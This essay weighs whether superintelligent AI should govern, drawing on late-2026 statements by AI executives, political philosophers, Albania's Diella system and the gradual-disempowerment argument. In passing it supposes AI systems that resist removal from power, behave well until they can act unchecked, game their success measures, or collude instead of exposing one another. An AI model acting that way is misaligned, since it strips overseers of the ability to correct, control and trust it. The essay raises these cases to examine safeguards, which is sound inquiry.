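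*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 25 November, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills attributed this to unnamed people familiar with the company's internal discussions. She also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI when lives are at stake.

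Other executives had already spoken against the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote on 22 November that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*. Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

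Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces his statement. He wrote that supporters of autocracy have claimed since ancient Greece that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He thinks people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency even if those supporters were right, and that this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI".

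He distinguished governing from tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, where more automation could save many lives. The distinction is useful, but some decisions are hard to classify. Deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, yet in a 2024 essay Amodei described a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people. He offered this only as one possibility, and said the AI could derive its choices from human values.

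The report and the denial could both be true, since Amodei may oppose an idea that some of his staff favour. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. The closest thing to contrary evidence he found was a 2023 company slide describing a "utopia ruled by god in a box", and he doubts it went through full corporate approval. All the executives also had commercial reasons to sound reassuring. Anthropic had sold shares to the public a week earlier, and Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, notes that the price fell below its starting level that day.

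On 30 November Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman made a more specific proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and governments or companies could relax these limits as safety methods improve. Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'* quotes their reason, that people might be unable to control even perfectly aligned AI (AI that reliably pursues the goals people intended) if it was vastly beyond their understanding. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI would set the limits mainly by perplexity, which is calculated from the "loss" the company had already proposed as a yardstick. Jared Kaplan's objection about later training therefore also applies to these limits.

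A limit that kept machines from becoming much wiser would postpone the question of whether they should govern. Mowshowitz thinks there is no other good way to avoid it. He argues that every plan he knows for building superintelligence and keeping people in charge would either fail or lead to something worse than handing control to the machines. If he is right, anyone who wants superintelligence also needs an answer to the old question of whether the wise should rule.

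### The case for rule by the wise

Plato gave the classic argument for rule by the wise in the *Republic*, in the fourth century BC. He compares a democracy to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm although none has learned navigation. His ideal city would train its rulers, the guardians, for decades and forbid them private property, so they could not use their office to get rich. A superintelligence might meet both requirements better than any philosopher, since it would know far more and have no family that could profit from its position.

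The American philosopher Jason Brennan defends a modern version, called epistocracy or rule by the knowledgeable, in *Against Democracy* (2016). Brennan thinks voters wrong one another much as a jury wrongs a defendant when it ignores the evidence, because most know little about politics and their choices bind everybody. In one of his proposals, everyone would vote and also take a quiz on basic political facts. A statistician would then use a model to estimate how the public would have voted if everyone had got full marks, and that estimate would decide the result.

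A machine might also solve problems that governments cannot solve because they do not trust one another. In 1946, for example, a machine that both sides trusted could have inspected every Soviet factory and reported only whether anyone was building a bomb, without giving American bombers a list of targets. If such machines could prevent even one major war, refusing to use them would let a great many people die, and those people would have gained very little from governing themselves.

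The weakest part of this case is the assumption that a machine would have no interests of its own. Almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to keep its power, so even a machine without greed could resist being removed from power. If developers solve this problem, most of the philosophical objections to rule by the wise remain, because they are meant to hold even when the ruler is benevolent.

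### Why an expert is not automatically a boss

The political scientist Robert Dahl wrote one of the fullest modern replies to Plato in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989). Dahl argued that guardians would need to know what is good for people and how to bring it about, and to want this more than power or money. He thought no group had ever shown that it met these requirements. Technical expertise is not enough to meet them, because a physicist can know how a nuclear weapon works without knowing when to risk a war.

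*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) points out that a superintelligence might have the knowledge that Dahl thought no human could have, so this part of the case against autocracy does not apply "word for word" to AI. Two of Dahl's other points apply better. Many political decisions are about which risks and losses to accept, and these may have no correct answer for a wiser mind to find. People also develop judgement and a sense of responsibility by governing themselves. If they stopped, they would probably get worse at it, as doctors may when they rely on software.

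Palfrey (2026), in *If AI thinks for us, democracy will suffer*, claims that AI cannot decide which outcomes are worth pursuing. Taken literally, this is wrong, since any chatbot will rank possible futures if asked. It is more plausible that the choice belongs to the people who will live with it, however well a machine ranks the options. Even a perfect prediction of their vote could not replace the vote, just as a bank that correctly predicts a customer would accept a loan still may not sign the contract for her.

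David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that political questions may have better and worse answers, and some people may know the better ones, but this knowledge does not by itself entitle them to give orders. A doctor who knows exactly what her patient should eat has no right to control his meals. Estlund thinks political power needs a justification that is acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people will disagree about who is wise. An exam for voters, for example, would favour groups with better schools, whose members might share prejudices that the exam did not detect.

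This objection would be weaker against a machine with a superb public record, since people would have less reason to doubt its wisdom. Estlund also accepts that people can have a duty to obey without having agreed to. After a plane crash, a passenger would be wrong to refuse when a flight attendant orders him to help the injured. A supporter of machine rule could say the same about a pandemic that people could stop only by following the machine's instructions. However, the passenger can see the injured people and can tell when the emergency is over. If the machine alone could judge when the emergency was over, it could stay in charge indefinitely.

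### Reasons people can follow and power they can resist

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls argues that governments should use their power only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens could endorse. Officials therefore owe citizens reasons they can assess. Rost distinguishes two ways a machine could fail to provide them. Its reasoning might be *opaque*, meaning people lack the tools to read it, a problem engineers may be able to fix. It might also be *incomprehensible*, meaning people could read every step and still not follow it. Rost thinks incomprehensibility is likely, because a superintelligence limited to reasoning people could follow would lose much of its advantage.

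A machine could offer a simplified explanation, as doctors do for patients. But a patient can ask another doctor whether the explanation leaves out anything important, and people might have nobody to ask about a superintelligence. Rawls applies his demand mainly to constitutional questions and basic justice, so it would not rule out letting a machine time traffic lights by a method nobody understood.

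In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argues that a slave whose master is kind and never interferes with him is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. On this view, freedom requires *non-domination*, meaning that nobody has unchecked power over you. People ruled by a benevolent superintelligence would therefore be unfree, like the slave, unless they could effectively challenge it.

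The philosopher Thomas Simpson argued in 2017 that this sets an impossible standard. If unused power is enough to make people unfree, nobody is free, because a large enough group of citizens could band together and oppress the rest. Armies could also overthrow most governments. One reply is that a coup needs the cooperation of thousands of people, each of whom might refuse. A superintelligence running many copies of itself would not face that obstacle, so its power would be less limited than a general's, even if Simpson is right that no society fully avoids domination.

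### Authority earned by a track record

Joseph Raz's theory leaves the most room for machine authority. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) he argues that an authority is normally legitimate over a person if she would do better at what she already has reason to do by following its directives than by trusting her own judgement. She does not need to understand the authority's reasoning. An authority's scope can also differ from person to person. A government may have authority over most people on drug safety, but not over a pharmacologist who knows more than its officials.

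By this test, a superintelligence could have authority over everyone on a great many subjects. Raz makes an exception for matters where deciding for yourself is more important than deciding correctly, perhaps including whom to marry. Plato and his critics disagree, roughly, about whether a nation's laws belong in this exception.

People would also need evidence that the machine really did better, and a track record is poor evidence about rare disasters. Suppose a machine makes 300 decisions without a serious mistake. If it had a 1% chance of a serious mistake each time, the probability of such a clean record would still be

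0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

By the usual statistical standard, the record therefore only just rules out an error rate of 1%. That rate would be acceptable for parking fines but far too high for nuclear crises, and no government will face 300 nuclear crises in which to test the machine. A clean record is also little help in identifying a machine that behaves well only until it has enough power to act without constraint.

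Rost adds that a ruling machine would change the world so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it. It might also understand the official measures of its success well enough to improve the figures without improving people's lives. Economists have similar trouble judging a central bank, but they can at least compare it with other countries' central banks. If a single machine governed the whole world, there would be nothing to compare it with.

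### Rost's six conditions

Tony Rost heads an institute that studies how people might govern superintelligence. He considers a more modest arrangement than Plato's, in which a superintelligence has one limited job, such as checking whether states comply with a treaty. Existing governments keep all their other powers, can suspend or replace the machine, and must regularly vote to renew its mandate. He also assumes that the machine is at least trying to do its job. He then tests the arrangement against six conditions from political theory and AI safety research:

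| Condition | What it requires | Rost's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | people can assess the reasons for decisions | fails, and needs new theory |
| Non-domination | people can effectively contest the machine's power | fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | the machine does only what lower levels of government cannot | fails, but better design might help |
| Resilience | government keeps working if the machine breaks down | fails, but better design might help |
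| Accountability | overseers can see what it does, demand answers and impose penalties | depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | people can correct it or shut it down | depends on technical progress |

The machine fails on subsidiarity because its job would keep growing. Legislatures that saw it do well might vote to give it more work, or it might exceed its mandate in a crisis and receive approval afterwards. Any job also has vague boundaries, since checking a treaty on weapons can easily lead to questions about trade or energy. Rost thinks independent courts with the power to enforce a clear mandate might help. The machine fails on resilience because everyone would depend on one system, though several systems that checked one another might solve that.

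He is more pessimistic about legitimacy and non-domination. Governments usually deal with an overbearing institution by replacing its officials or narrowing its powers. With a superhuman AI, the problem comes from the difference in ability, which reorganising the institution would not change.

Corrigibility has an old precedent. In an emergency, the Roman Republic could appoint a dictator with almost unlimited power for up to six months. According to tradition, Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, won his war in sixteen days and resigned at once. But other Romans could put social and political pressure on a dictator who wanted to stay, and he was no more capable than the senators opposing him.

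Rost's most original argument is that the checks on a superintelligence would fail together. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still question its governor and the government can eventually appoint another. Suppose that three such checks each miss a serious abuse one time in five. If they fail independently, all three will miss it only

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%

of the time. If they always fail together, the figure is 20%. Rost thinks the checks on a superintelligence would be much closer to the second case, because understanding its reasons, judging its performance and contesting its decisions all depend on people being able to evaluate it.

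This is a good reason not to be reassured by a long list of safeguards. But checks can also fail together without a superhuman machine, as they did before the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators, credit-rating agencies and the banks' own risk managers missed many of the same dangers. People could work out afterwards what had gone wrong in that case, which they might not be able to do if a superhuman machine were involved.

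Rost tested his framework on six existing arrangements in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026). He rates legitimacy and non-domination as "strained" in criminal sentencing, even though risk scores like the one in the Loomis case are simple. American regulation of medical AI does better, with "strong" accountability. The strain in the courts therefore comes from secrecy and weak rules rather than superior machines. Rost was the only person who rated the six cases, and he admits that they cannot separate the effect of more capable AI from that of badly designed institutions.

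### Whether rulers and ruled need comparable minds

Rost claims that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. This is too broad, because the assumption belongs mainly to modern democratic theory. For centuries many people accepted kings who claimed to rule by the will of a God whose reasons nobody could fully understand. Still, these kings had human minds, and their subjects could often guess what they wanted.

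Rost recognises that a framework built from democratic theory might make a superintelligence illegitimate by definition. He replies that the test is not rigged, because existing institutions get varied results. This shows that the framework can distinguish between human institutions, but not that a machine which ended war and famine would be illegitimate. Someone who cares only about outcomes could accept all of Rost's analysis and still want the machine to govern.

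Democracy can also work when citizens have less expertise than the people in charge, as long as somebody capable of checking those people is on the citizens' side. Very few voters could check a central bank's economic models, so they rely on opposition politicians, journalists and academics who can, and who would gain from exposing a mistake. Similarly, children cannot effectively supervise their parents, but teachers, doctors and courts can step in.

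Other AI systems might play this role for people living under a superintelligence. The idea resembles the American separation of powers, through which James Madison hoped rival officials' ambitions would keep one another in check. Several AIs could criticise one another's plans and might expose one another's lies. Rost thinks this might also reduce domination, and that any workable proposal would probably need it.

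However, the AIs might share the same faults, or gain more by cooperating than by informing on each other. If they disagreed honestly, people would have to choose between two arguments they could not follow. Even a perfect balance of power between the AIs might not make people free, because a balance protects a third party only if one of the powers needs its support or cares what happens to it. The United States and the Soviet Union restrained each other for decades during the Cold War, but this did not protect Hungary from the Soviet invasion of 1956.

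People could also ignore the reasoning and check the results, as Lean lets them do with mathematical proofs. This would work for some public services, such as a city's water supply, where residents could test the water without understanding how the machine scheduled the pumps. A decision to cut pensions to prevent a war in 30 years is much harder to test, because nobody could tell whether the war would have happened without the cuts. Rost suggests restricting a machine's authority to areas where people can assess the outcomes, but that would exclude many of the problems for which people most want a wiser ruler.

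### Acting on a moral verdict nobody understands

Most people take a pharmacist's word about the right dose, but many philosophers think taking someone's word about right and wrong is different. In a 2009 article, *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology*, Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who likes meat but has begun to see that eating it raises moral questions. Eleanor asks a reliable friend, who says it is wrong, and believes her without thinking further. Even if the friend is right, Hills thinks Eleanor lacks something important, because she does not understand why eating meat is wrong. She could not explain her decision to anyone else or work out whether the same reasons applied to leather shoes.

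David Enoch defends deference in a 2014 article. Suppose someone has to decide whether to support a war, and a friend has judged past wars better than he has. If he ignores the friend to think for himself, he is more likely to support an unjust war, and other people will suffer for his mistake. This argument is especially strong for officials. If an official gets 80% of hard cases right and a machine gets 95%, relying on the official means 15 more wrong decisions in every hundred, and his understanding of his own reasons would be little comfort to the people affected.

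Nobody knows how to measure the 95%. Researchers could test a machine on moral questions where almost everyone agrees, but a wiser machine would differ from people mainly on contested questions. If slave-owners in 1700 had consulted such a machine, many would have found its verdict on slavery absurd. A rule against acting on moral verdicts they did not understand would have let them ignore it, but a rule of always obeying the machine would let a faulty one lead people into an atrocity.

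A sensible compromise is to require stronger reasons when following a machine's verdict would do more harm. If the verdict is that a common practice is wrong, and giving it up would be a small sacrifice, people can stop while they look for the reasons. They should demand much more before they hurt somebody on the machine's advice. This helps less in government, where every option often hurts someone. Asking for an explanation may not be enough either, since a very persuasive machine could make people feel they understood when they didn't.

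Officials, like judges, also owe reasons to the people their decisions affect. If a minister deported a family on a machine's advice and told them only that the machine is usually right, they still wouldn't know why they in particular had to leave.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister. Diella had started that January as a chatbot that helped people use government services online, and it was nowhere near superintelligent. Prime Minister Edi Rama gave it a role in awarding public contracts, which has long been prone to corruption in Albania. In a recorded speech to parliament, Diella's animated figure said it had no personal ambitions or interests, which is much the same argument people make for a superintelligent ruler.

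A year later, prosecutors were investigating the state agency that had built Diella and still ran it. El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* reports that they suspected agency officials of rigging contracts for a criminal group, allegedly in return for bribes. The agency's director was under house arrest. The people who build and run a machine may have ambitions even if the machine has none, though there was no sign that anyone had used Diella itself to rig contracts.

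Diella had also governed much less than its title suggested. The head of Albania's procurement agency told reporters that the project was still in development and that staff had only just finished writing the technical specifications. Rama had said in March 2026 that he wanted AI procurement in place by 2027, according to NOA's *Anëtarësimi në BE/ Rama* (2026). In November Diella was mainly a public helpdesk, with about 20,000 interactions a day according to 24-ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*.

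No specific person was legally responsible for Diella's decisions, and the opposition took this problem to the Constitutional Court. Rama has since promised a second system, Gjoni, to work on procurement alongside Diella. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes him as saying that losing bidders will be able to check every page of the process by hand. Keeping this promise would largely meet Rawls's demand for reasons that people can assess. Such checks are feasible because a company that loses a road-building contract can understand the bids, but a superintelligence's reasons for rejecting a bid might be much harder to check.

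### Losing authority without deciding to

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their societies even if nobody chose this and no machine rebelled. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. In rich countries, for example, roughly half of tax revenue comes from income taxes and social security contributions, which people mostly pay on their wages. If machines did most of the work, a government could raise money and defend itself without most of its citizens, so it would have less reason to listen to them.

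Changes in one part of society would also speed up changes in others. Companies that made their money from AI could lobby for laws that favoured it. People who got their news and advice from AI might be slower to object, or might rely on the same systems to find out whether anything was wrong.

OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay giving the personal views of its executive Dean Ball, describes how competition could drive this process. Ball imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and invest money better than people can, even people using AI. Human managers would only slow this company down, so its owners would have a strong reason to stop interfering. Its competitors would then have to do the same or lose business. Ball does not welcome this. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes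 him as saying that people in the industry share an expectation that it is inevitable, not a belief that it is good.

Amodei's distinction between tasks and governing gives little protection against a gradual loss of this kind. A government could automate benefit claims, then tax audits, then police patrols and the drafting of laws. Each is a specific task that a minister could have good reasons to automate. After enough of these changes, elected officials might have few real decisions left.

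One good objection to this argument is that people do not lose political influence just because they stop working. Pensioners pay less tax than workers and almost never serve as soldiers, yet politicians court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that votes count only while officials, police and soldiers respect the result. At present, most of those people expect to draw a pension and have parents who already do. Machines that replaced them would have to respect elections without that stake.

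Well-aligned AI might also help people keep control by warning them about what they are losing and helping them organise, but this might not be enough. An assistant that faithfully serves a company's owner will help her beat her competitors, and it may advise her to hand more decisions to AI if that is how to beat them. Even if everyone had an obedient assistant, the economy could therefore end up under nobody's control.

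Governments can sometimes resist competitive pressure, however. Many countries banned child labour, even though factories that ignored the ban could have undercut the others. Governments could similarly require human directors for companies and human officials for certain decisions. Inspectors would have to check that these people were doing more than approving whatever the machine recommended. A legislature could also make every delegation to a machine expire unless legislators voted to renew it, but they could refuse only if there were still people who knew how to do the work.

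The evidence for gradual disempowerment is still thin, and the closest historical parallel is ambiguous. Governments that live on oil revenue need less from their taxpayers, and many of them are undemocratic, though political scientists disagree about how much oil is to blame. Norway became rich from oil and stayed democratic, but it had built strong democratic institutions before it found oil in 1969, while its government still depended on its citizens for nearly all of its income.
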